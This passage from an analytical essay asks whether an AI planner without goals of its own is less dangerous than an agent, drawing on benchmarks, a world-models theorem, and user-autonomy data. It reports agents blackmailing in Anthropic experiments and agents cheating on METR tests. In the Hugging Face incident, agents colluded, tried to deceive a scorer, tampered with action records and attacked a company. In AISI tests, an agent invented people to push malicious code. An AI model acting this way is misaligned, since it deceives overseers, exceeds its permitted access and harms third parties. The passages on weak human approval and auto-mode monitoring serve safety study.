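| SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% (Codex) |
| SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% (Codex) |

The commercial scaffolds did worse than the plain loop, mini-SWE-agent, in the Vals AI tests, but they also stopped sooner. Claude Opus 4.8 took about two minutes per problem in Claude Code. In mini-SWE-agent it took more than nine minutes and cost nearly three times as much. The plain loop may have done better simply because the model did more work.

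In the Center for AI Safety's tests, however, Codex helped every GPT model, and helped the two smaller versions of GPT-5.4 much more than the full one. The gap for the older GPT-5 was 25%. In METR's early measurements, GPT-5 also seemed to do better in Triframe than in ReAct, so a bare shell was probably not enough for that model.

A good scaffold can thus make a difference, and a careless test can easily underestimate a model. Epoch AI found that scores rose significantly when it upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits together, so we can't tell how much the scaffold contributed. Still, none of this suggests that a useful agent takes years to build. Codex is itself a loop that takes one action after another, with longer instructions and a better tool for editing files.

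### What happens before anyone writes the loop

A short loop can work well partly because developers have already trained the model to act. According to the SWE-agent team, language models in 2024 were good at chatting and not much else, so they needed complicated scaffolds to do useful work. By 2025 companies were training models specifically to code as agents. With one of these models, Claude Sonnet 4, the 100-line program solved 65% of the SWE-bench Verified problems. Anthropic had reported 70% with its own unreleased scaffold.

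This training mostly uses reinforcement learning, the trial and error that Varoquaux describes. For example, a developer might have the model attempt thousands of software problems in a loop much like the one at the start of this section, and use tests to check its solutions. The model gets a lot of practice at reading error messages, abandoning bad ideas and trying again, which the simple calculation of compounding errors leaves out.

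Older models lack this practice and sometimes can't use the same loop. When METR updated its time horizons, it left out some early models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, partly because running them would have required significant changes to the scaffold.

The company that trained the model behind an agent such as mini-SWE-agent did much of the work of turning a planner into an agent, and may have spent millions of pounds on it. The person who adds the loop does only the last and cheapest part, so describing the agent as a planner plus 100 lines of code is misleading.

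This may not matter much to someone worried about misuse, because a malicious user doesn't have to pay for the training. It does matter for Tallinn's more general claim that a trivial program can turn any good adviser into an effective agent. A planner that had never practised acting might write excellent plans but respond badly when something unexpected happened. A fair test would put two models in the same loop, both equally good at giving advice but only one with practice at acting. The leaderboards can't provide this test because newer models generally have both more knowledge and more practice.

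Leaving out the loop isn't enough to build the adviser that Karnofsky wanted if the model has already learned to act, because a user can put the loop back. To keep the model hard to turn into an agent, a developer might also have to train it without practice at acting, which would probably make it less useful. Whether such practice also gives a model aims of its own is a separate question.

### Does a good agent need a model of the world?

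*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent that can reach many different goals requiring several steps must understand a good deal about what its actions lead to. Under those assumptions, training can't produce such an agent by teaching it good habits alone.

Richens and colleagues consider a world with a finite number of states, where the agent can see which state it is in and each action has fixed probabilities of leading to other states. The agent is a function that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action, so all its goals are supplied. A world model is a set of estimates of those probabilities. They show how to calculate one just by giving the agent different goals and observing its actions.

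In a simplified version of the method, a courier arrives on time with some probability that we don't know but the agent may have learned. We tell the agent that it will send 100 parcels and must use its first action to choose what counts as success, either at most *k* arriving on time or more than *k*. If the agent chooses "more than *k*" for every *k* up to 69 and "at most *k*" from 70 onwards, the probability must be about 70%. The agent never stated this number, but it couldn't have chosen so well without having learned something equivalent to it.

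For an agent that can handle goals with up to *n* steps, and whose chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, the error in the estimate of a probability *P* is at most

```
√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )
```

If *P* is 0.7, *n* is 101 and the agent is perfect, the estimate is within about 0.065 of the true value. If the agent succeeds only half as often as a perfect one (δ = 0.5), the maximum error rises to about 0.092. Even an agent that often fails must therefore have a fairly accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. But the guarantee is weak for very rare events, because an error of 0.01 is small relative to a probability of 0.7 but ten times as large as a probability of 0.001.

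The method was also tested on agents in a random artificial world with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the estimates were still accurate on average as long as the agents did well on most of the long goals.

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that only has to reach its goal on the very next step. Richens and colleagues construct one that always makes the best choice whatever the probabilities are, so its behaviour contains no information about those probabilities. The original proof also assumes that an agent sees the whole state of the world, which real agents rarely do. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to cases where some of the state is hidden, and finds that less general agents also contain enough information to construct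 a model.

This result makes step 1 of the argument more plausible, because an agent that learned to deliver parcels, repair machines and book flights would have learned facts about the world that could also help it pursue goals it wasn't trained on, including harmful ones.

A system with an excellent world model may still be a poor agent. In Yudkowsky's Rubik's Cube example, knowing where any sequence of moves leads isn't enough to find a good one. Karnofsky's first two-line sketch would be no use as the `model` in the loop at the start of this section, because it could predict the result of an action but not propose one. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could learn a world model and still fail because it plans badly. They also point out that their theorem proves only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

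## What do goals of its own add to a planner's danger?

Suppose training has left a courier-booking agent with a lasting aim of sending business to one company. A new prompt won't remove this aim, because it is in the model's parameters. If the aim had come from a customer's request, the customer could have withdrawn the request.

Differences like this are the best reason to reject the strong conclusion that a planner is equally dangerous with or without goals of its own.

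### Harm that nobody requested

The earlier model covers only harm that somebody requests. If the planner has a harmful goal of its own, we have to add a separate quantity:

```
requested harm   = N × q × e × c
unrequested harm = N × a × s
```

Here *N* is the number of requests, as before, *a* is the share of them during which the system acts on its own goal, and *s* is the chance that such an attempt succeeds. In the starting example, a million requests led to 0.5 expected harmful successes. Suppose the system also acts on its own goal once in every 10,000 requests, and one attempt in ten succeeds. That adds ten expected harmful successes. A company that turned away every malicious customer would prevent the 0.5 but not the ten, because those happen while the system is working for customers who intend no harm.

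Goals of its own also make a model's failures more likely to happen together. Every copy of a model has the same parameters, so if training gives one copy a goal, the others probably have it too. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of having a harmful goal, which would lead to 1,000 harmful successes. The expected number is again ten, but the actual number will probably be zero, with a small chance of about a thousand. Harmful successes by malicious customers are less likely to happen together because these customers mostly act separately and want different things.

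A protective owned goal, such as a lasting concern for people's safety, would instead reduce the requested harm.

### Resistance, hiding and waiting

A system with a lasting goal has a reason to stop people from changing it, because a retrained version would no longer pursue that goal. It also has a reason to hide the goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with bad internal objectives might seem helpful and obedient because good behaviour is useful to it.

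*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls this kind of system an "agentic insider threat", comparing it to an employee who passes every security check but has absorbed a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals. It concludes that no test before release can detect such a system, since by definition it behaves correctly during tests. But real systems may not fit that definition. A system with a bad goal might still make a mistake during a test, particularly if it can't reliably tell tests from ordinary use.

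Defenders of the strong conclusion can reply that a supplied goal creates the same incentives for as long as the task lasts, such as the parcel agent's incentive to resist being switched off until its parcel arrives. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* asked whether the agents would have resisted being turned off if shutdown meant a worse score on their test. They could have resisted without having any goal beyond the test.

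A commenter on the philosopher Maarten Boudry's blog argues that such systems have objectives tied to a task and no stake in their own continuation, whereas evolved creatures have goals that carry over from one situation to another and a drive for self-preservation. This seems right once the task is over, but it goes too far while the task is under way, because an agent that is still needed to finish the job has an instrumental stake in continuing until then.

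The reply becomes stronger as tasks get longer. Booking a courier takes minutes, but an owner could also tell an agent to keep a shop stocked until further notice, and this supplied goal might last for years. It might also be hard to withdraw. If the agent scores plans only by how full the shelves are, it would treat an order to stop as another obstacle to keeping them full.

A supplied goal still differs from a goal of the agent's own in two ways. The shop's owner can read the prompt to see what the agent is aiming at, whereas a goal that emerged during training may go unnoticed. Long-term deception also only makes sense for a goal that lasts long enough to benefit from it, and an agent whose task ends today gains nothing from being trusted next year. If agents only receive short tasks, a supplied goal might make them fight a shutdown, but it wouldn't give them a reason to spend months pretending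 to be harmless.

### Measuring how hard models try

It is hard to tell whether a competent planner without goals of its own already exists, because the same behaviour can fit several explanations. Researchers can, however, measure how fully a model pursues the goal in its prompt, which Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) call goal-directedness in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They wanted to separate this from ability, since a model can fail a task either for lack of ability or by not using the abilities it has.

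In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower from simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. A single reading of a 10-centimetre block is therefore typically off by about 1 centimetre, while the average of 25 readings is off by about 0.2 centimetres.

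Everitt and colleagues also tested how accurately each model could estimate a block's height when it had nothing else to do. They used those errors to simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured just as carefully while building. The score compares its actual towers with these simulated ones and with towers built at random:

```
goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full ability − random)
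```

Suppose the blocks are 6, 8 and 10 centimetres high, so the combined height of a randomly chosen pair averages 16. If a model could average 17.8 by using its full ability but actually averages 17.2, it gains 1.2 centimetres over random choice out of a possible 1.8, for a score of about 0.67. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it does as well as it can.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They ran each task and subtask with 30 random seeds and with three, four and five blocks. In some of the other tasks, the model had to arrange the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one version, each building action had a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted the model.

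Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but they seemed to fall somewhat short on tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only one step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then started building without taking them. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they remained well below what it could have achieved.

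The models ranked in roughly the same order on each task, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait, but a stable trait isn't necessarily a goal. Everitt and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish promptly, which would compete with careful measuring. If so, the models had harmless goals of their own that made them worse at pursuing the goal in the prompt. The experiment can't confirm this because it only measures how well models pursue the goal they are given.

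It also provides little evidence about the agents of 2026. The tests took place in March and April 2025, and the results exclude models trained to reason at length, which often made up the environment's responses instead of waiting for them. A year later, OpenAI was dealing with agents that kept working on impossible tasks for days.

### Blackmail and cheating

In 2025 Anthropic ran experiments in which models had considerable freedom to act and met obstacles to their goals. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints Anthropic's post about the results, *Agentic Misalignment*. According to the reprinted text, models from every major company tested showed at least some willingness to do harm. They resorted to blackmail and corporate espionage, and in extreme scenarios to actions that could lead to someone's death. Anthropic was not aware of any such behaviour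 in real use at the time.

These experiments show that an agent can choose a harmful step when nobody has asked for harm. They are weaker evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary work, because the experimenters chose the obstacles. If a model blackmails someone to finish its assigned work, the assigned goal is enough to explain the blackmail.

One way to test whether a model has a goal of its own is to keep the threat to the model but remove any assigned goal that the threat would interfere with. If the model still resorts to blackmail, it may have a goal of staying in use. It may also just be continuing the scenario the way similar stories usually go, so the result would need checking in settings that look less like fiction.

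Cheating on tests raises a similar problem. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) found that models that cheated on METR's tests were aware that this went against what users intended. This rules out the simplest kind of bad specification, in which the model misunderstands the request. But a planner can represent the user's wishes accurately and still give them no weight, just as `cheapest` ignores the delivery times in its table. That would be a fault in how the planner scores its options, and it might or might not come with an aim that lasts beyond the test.

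### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

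These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation during six days at OpenAI. They found that about 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public.

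The agents clearly started with a goal they had been given, and the tasks were badly specified. The instructions told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. But according to the benchmark's creators, around 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board were among those 198.

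Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without using the flaw. Submitting them would have earned a perfect score, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check where a flag came from. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and expected such a check, so many spent days looking for ways to deceive it.

METR judged that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand the scorer, and less to steal answers. One reason was that many agents were already confident their tasks were impossible. The investigators also had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents wrote down around the time they joined the attack.

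| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had several reasons, so we can't tell from the 97 and the 89 which mattered more. METR also didn't have time to check the labels carefully.

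Deceiving the scorer wouldn't achieve the goal of breaking into a program through a particular flaw, so the agents were trying to get a pass mark. They may have taken this goal from the prompt, which mentioned the scoring. Or training may have left the model with a lasting aim of scoring well on whatever task it received. On the definitions used here, this lasting aim would be an owned goal, even though the details change with every task.

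OpenAI's account gives some support to the second explanation. During a training run that contributed to the internal model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, and training then reinforced this behaviour. The model therefore already had this tendency when it began the ExploitGym tasks. But a tendency to cheat could be a collection of habits that helped during training, with no single aim behind them.

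If a model has a goal of its own, the goal should persist when the prompt changes. After the incident, OpenAI tested how readily models compromise infrastructure while doing ExploitGym tasks. The rate of compromise could fall by more than a factor of 100 when the models ran with ChatGPT's scaffold and standing instructions. This suggests that the behaviour depended heavily on the circumstances. It doesn't rule out a lasting aim, because the new instructions might have made the model less likely to act on the aim without removing it.

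### Goals from other agents

Some of the agents' actions are hard to explain as attempts to pass their own tests. A few risked failing their tasks so that others could learn about the scorer. One agent set up a script to send information to the message board after its own run had ended, and described this as altruistic. Another had much of its budget left and worried about giving it up, but agreed to end its run early after other agents urged it to.

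These might be signs of a shared goal that didn't come from the prompt, though there are more ordinary explanations too. Many of the volunteers thought they had already spoiled their chances by seeing a flag they shouldn't have, so they had little to lose. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, and METR thought agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions.

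In that case, other agents supplied the goals. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent stopped because it thought running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another agent wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as permission and continued. No person had asked for the attack, so a company that only screened its users would have missed this goal, just as it would miss a goal of the agent's own. The distinction between supplied goals and an agent's own goals is less useful for predicting danger when agents can supply goals to one another.

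Some agents refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical. One deleted its script for studying the scorer because the script might have interfered with its task. If copies of a model shared a strong aim of helping the group, we would expect them to agree more than this, although each copy had read different messages and had a different amount of its budget left.

The commenter on Boudry's blog points out that there is no evidence that the agents resisted shutdown. That is reassuring, but the incident was a poor test of resistance. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR thinks an outside process probably ended their runs without warning, which would have given them no chance to resist.

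The agents that volunteered to end their runs are better evidence against a drive to stay switched on. But even this evidence is ambiguous, because a goal that many copies share doesn't depend on any one copy surviving. An agent with such a goal might end its own run to help the other copies achieve it.

The agents' attempts to hide their actions fit the aim of passing the test better than they fit a secret long-term goal. METR found that at least 20% of the agents it studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and that in the cases it saw, the aim was to deceive the automated scorer. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood Research, wrote in a summary of the findings that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

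The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR called for studies of the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training and deployment had produced them. But METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training, and its investigators had no access to the internal model. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of about 1,300 transcripts, even though copies of it had taken part in the attack. Commenters on the LessWrong version of the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticised all three limits. With these gaps, we can't tell from the evidence whether the model had a lasting aim of scoring well.

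Breunig (2026), in *Models Are Designed to Persist, Reason, and Coordinate*, objects that media coverage exaggerated the models' agency and hid the people who trained and tested them. He argues that the laboratories deliberately build in the abilities that make these models such good hackers. This usefully corrects the idea that persistence alone reveals a will of the model's own. But it doesn't make models less likely to have goals of their own, because developers could build in a lasting goal as easily as a useful skill.

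### The 19 actions in AISI's tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour later in July, while testing seven models on simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

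| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These shares are a poor guide to how often each model would misbehave elsewhere. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort. Agents in other runs also found and reused accounts and material that an earlier agent had left, so the runs were not independent.

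In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that any of the actions had caused real harm. AISI had allowed internet access and turned off the developers' cybersecurity filters, so the public wouldn't encounter the same conditions.

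According to AISI, the agent was trying to complete the task it had been set, so its goal was supplied. That goal was also badly specified. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended limits. Nobody had told it not to deceive people. But the mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

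Schneier (2026) calls such incidents "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. The name fits AISI's explanation, since Bostrom's genies also work on one command at a time.

A firm doesn't normally have to tell its human couriers not to forge signatures, because most of them have a lasting concern for honesty or for avoiding prison. AISI says it hadn't previously been clear that models with alignment training, which is meant to make them behave acceptably, needed to be told not to deceive people. The incident may therefore show that a protective goal was missing or too weak, without showing that the model had a harmful goal of its own.

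Even that depends on what the agent believed. AISI can't say for certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it thought it was in a fictional test. If it thought the maintainer was part of the simulation, it would have had less reason to hold back. The evidence on hiding is just as unclear. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but exposure would have ruined its plan whether or not it had any aim beyond the task. To find out whether such an agent has a lasting aim, researchers would have to check whether it keeps hiding things after the task is solved or cancelled.

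### A predictor without aims

If having goals of its own makes an AI system more dangerous, developers could try to build one without them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without trying to bring about any outcome. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, has since founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

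One proposed method is to train the system towards an objective that doesn't depend on its interactions with the real world. Suppose a program predicts whether couriers will be late and earns a reward whenever its published forecasts come true. If customers cancel their orders after reading that a courier will be late, and the courier then drops the route, the program is rewarded for causing the delay. If it learns only from last year's records instead, nothing it outputs can change the answers, so training can't reward it for influencing events.

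They also suggest asking the system only counterfactual questions, which are about what would happen under conditions that may not be the real ones. For example, people could ask what would happen to a patient if nobody ever saw the prediction. This would address the problem Yudkowsky raised in 2012, because a report that frightens the patient to death would gain no accuracy from his reaction.

These methods are meant to stop goals from developing inside the system. They don't stop a person from putting a goal outside it, as Tallinn's master program does. A master program attached to a pure predictor still needs a source of plans worth testing, but today a language model could suggest some:

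```
plans = [suggest(goal) for i in range(100)]
best = max(plans, key=predicted_success)
```

Suppose only 1% of the suggested plans would work, but the predictor can recognise those plans. If the plans succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of the 100 works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 1,000 suggestions, it is above 99.99%. A poor planner and an excellent predictor could therefore make a good planner together, even though the predictor has no goals and never proposes anything. These figures are the best case for whoever attaches the code, because real predictors would make mistakes and a weak language model might never suggest a plan that works for a very hard goal.

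Bengio and colleagues propose, among other uses, that a Scientist AI serve as a research tool for building smarter AI more safely, including superintelligent AI, because they think using agents for that work would be particularly dangerous. Whether the resulting systems had goals of their own would depend on what the researchers asked for and how well they could check the Scientist AI's answers.

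## Do defaults keep planners in advisory use?

Most people never add code to the software they use, so if companies deliver planners as advisers, few may become agents, even if converting them is easy. A critic who gives this reply to Tallinn can accept steps 1 to 3 of the argument and dispute only step 4, that someone will convert the planner.

### How software normally works

In Karnofsky and Tallinn, on 22 June 2011, Karnofsky claimed that nearly all software so far had worked as a partner to people, offering them predictions and suggestions and ways to examine both. He said people connected software to something that acts only once they were very confident it was safe. Because software that advised people was useful, safe and easy to build, he thought people should expect AGI to take the same form. A day earlier, he had said he expected that developers wouldn't give a budding AGI an open-ended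 task with full authority to intervene in the world.

In his 2012 post, Karnofsky wrote that a tool "ought to be our default picture" of AGI. Every application he knew of seemed to be a tool, including Google Search, Siri and the chess program Rybka.

Yudkowsky responded with examples of software that acts without human approval. Computers reallocate their own memory, cars adjust their own fuel mixture, factory robots move without a worker approving each movement, and high-frequency trading programs place orders within microseconds. He thought Karnofsky had overestimated how much software gives advice because people mostly notice the small share they interact with. In his view, programmers keep a person in the decision only when the person's contribution justifies including them, and it usually doesn't.

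Yudkowsky was probably right about most software, but Karnofsky had allowed for programs that act once people trust them. Engineers can test a fuel controller for years, and all it can do is choose a fuel mixture. None of Yudkowsky's examples is a general planner. But they do suggest that Karnofsky may have seen so many programs that only gave advice because those programs weren't yet good enough for anyone to want them to act alone.

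Karnofsky later became less confident in his argument about tools and agents. He described how his views on AI risk had changed in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) and gave his reasons in a longer companion document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had come to think that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool, and that it was likely to produce systems whose reasoning people couldn't inspect. He also hadn't seen any AI researcher respond to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with an argument like his, so he doubted that the distinction was as important as he had thought, though he still saw some potential in tools.

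*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) made a related forecast that AI would develop as a growing range of services, each doing a bounded task, which together could do everything people wanted from a general intelligence. Drexler objected that studies of superintelligence usually picture AI as the mind of a rational agent, an idea that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. A service needn't be an adviser, since the program that books one courier and then stops would count as a service even though nobody approves the booking. Drexler's forecast therefore concerns how much each system does, whereas Karnofsky's concerns who carries out the plan.

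### Who predicted better?

West (2023) put this question to the Effective Altruism Forum in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, posted on 8 April 2023. GPT-4 had been out for less than a month and AutoGPT for only a few days.

JP Addison answered that both sides had been "fairly wrong". He said single systems could do many more things than Karnofsky's side would have predicted, but were also "extremely non-agentic", which surprised him because he would have expected such general ability to require agency. He was tempted to call it a draw, though he thought Karnofsky had been right on the narrower claim that AI needn't be agentic. Another commenter questioned "extremely", pointing out that Microsoft's chatbot Sydney had tried to talk users out of shutting it down.

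Daniel Kokotajlo, who has since become known for his AI forecasts, thought the default path led to agents and that people would have to coordinate to avoid building them. He said he would be "very wrong and very surprised" if in five years the most advanced systems were still basically autocomplete, couldn't take long series of actions without a person and couldn't learn as they went along, and this wasn't because people had coordinated to slow down. In a LessWrong post on the same question, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, one commenter credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing generative AI but thought Gwern was winning, because people were turning these models into agents as fast as they could.

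Kokotajlo's five years end in April 2028, but it is already fairly clear that he was right. He would be wrong only if all his conditions held, and agents now carry out long series of actions with nobody involved. Addison's "extremely non-agentic" fairly described the systems of April 2023, but it doesn't fit those that companies have sold since. Anthropic says that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, has more than doubled since late 2025, and that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

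Drexler's forecast has been more accurate than Karnofsky's on one point, since most of these agents receive a bounded job and stop when they finish it. But the same general model does the jobs that Drexler expected many different services to do.

None of this shows how much freedom people give their agents. An agent that asks before every command is still close to Karnofsky's adviser, and Claude Code worked that way by default until August 2026.

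### How often people let the agent act

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how people used that setting. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Some of this increase may arise because only heavy users reached the higher session counts. The data covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the results came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged nearly five a day. These users may have been more willing than others to let the agent run from the beginning.

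Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work between messages from the user). Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Stepping in later is still supervision, and it can save a long task that is going in the wrong direction, but it can't undo an email that the agent has already sent.

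Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Their length didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks that greater ability can't be the only cause and that existing models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. If so, habit and default settings were holding some agents back, as we would expect if the reply about defaults is right.

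Anthropic also studied 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. It used Claude to classify them, because privacy rules prevented its staff from reading the data themselves. About 73% of the actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. Some of those may have been simulations, and people may have checked others at a stage that Anthropic couldn't see.

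People were also involved less often in the work that demanded the most planning. A person was involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. The share of actions without a person was therefore about two and a half times as high on the most complex tasks.

### What is an approval worth?

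Even when an agent asks for permission, the person may not really be deciding. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and blamed "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 97% of the commands are fine, a perfect reviewer will approve 97%. Reviewers should be judged by which commands they reject. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. A perfect reviewer rejects only those ten. Someone who rejects 3% at random turns down 300 requests but, on average, stops only 0.3 of the dangerous ones.

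To find out which kind of reviewer people are, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. In each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Just 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

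Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which another AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as too risky. The results imply the following breakdown.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode caught 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. If both the tester and auto mode had checked every command, they would have caught 943, so the tester would have added less than one percentage point. Of the ten dangerous requests in the example, about 8.6 would get past people like these testers and about 1.1 would get past auto mode.

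Anthropic was testing its own product, so other researchers should repeat the study before anyone relies on the exact figures. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad command. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual. The drop during long sessions is plausible, because each request takes a little attention and nearly every approval turns out fine. Gwern predicted that people will check a tool AI's answers less as they use and trust it more (quoted by a commenter in West).

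People may pay more attention when there is less to check. Anthropic reports that when Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. That is encouraging for Karnofsky, whose tool would show a plan instead of asking about hundreds of separate commands. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another way of writing the program, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they would notice.

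These results weaken the reply about defaults in a way that Tallinn and Yudkowsky didn't mention. A product can ask permission for every action and still work much like an agent, because its user approves almost everything. The reply depends on a default that keeps *e* low, where *e* is the share of harmful plans that someone or something runs in the earlier model. If people reject only 13.6% of dangerous commands, asking them lowers *e* from 1 to just 0.86.

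### When the default changes

Karnofsky had expected people not to connect software to something that acts until they were very confident that this was safe. Many users of Claude Code have been less cautious. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off entirely, a setting that it calls unsafe in most situations. Some of those users may have been running the agent on an isolated machine, where it could do little damage. Others kept the checks but made broad exceptions. By June 2026, nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without approval, and most of these rules allowed practically any command.

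Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced auto mode as an option, called asking for approval every time "a safe default" but said it kept people from starting a large task and walking away. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans started in auto mode unless the user had chosen something else. In October, the company announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Large businesses still had to switch auto mode on, though Anthropic planned to change that too.

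This change may well have made Claude Code safer, if auto mode does catch so many more dangerous commands than people do. But it also removes the default that the reply relies on. People who use a product as it comes will now use an agent instead of an adviser, and inertia will keep them doing so.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, even as its ability grows. Anthropic's decision shows that they do have this choice, but also have reasons to choose more autonomy. The company says that auto mode's users on its business plans complete about 25% more code changes, which fits Gwern's argument that owners gain by removing the human check. The figure doesn't prove that auto mode caused the difference, because its adopters may already have been more productive.

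### The people who don't keep it

Suppose a company makes its planner advisory by default, and 99.9% of its million users leave it that way. The other 1,000 turn it into an agent. How much the default helps depends on whether the harm comes from ordinary users or from a few unusual ones.

The number of accidents depends on what the average user does. If one agent in 1,000 causes a serious accident each year, such as deleting a firm's records, a million agents would cause about 1,000 accidents and 1,000 agents would cause about one. Suppose ten of the million users want to do something terrible and need an agent for it. They have a strong reason to change the default setting, and it takes a few seconds, so all ten will probably be among the 1,000 users who have agents. If they changed it only as often as everyone else, the expected number of them with an agent would be 0.01.

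| | Everyone has an agent | 99.9% keep the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Serious accidents per year | 1,000 | 1 |
| Determined attackers with an agent | 10 | 10 |

The default therefore greatly reduces the harm from lost files, leaked passwords and badly specified requests, because the total damage depends on how many people run agents. It does very little to prevent an attack that could kill thousands of people, because one determined user is enough. AutoGPT users had to approve each step unless they switched on "continuous mode", as the creator of ChaosGPT did.

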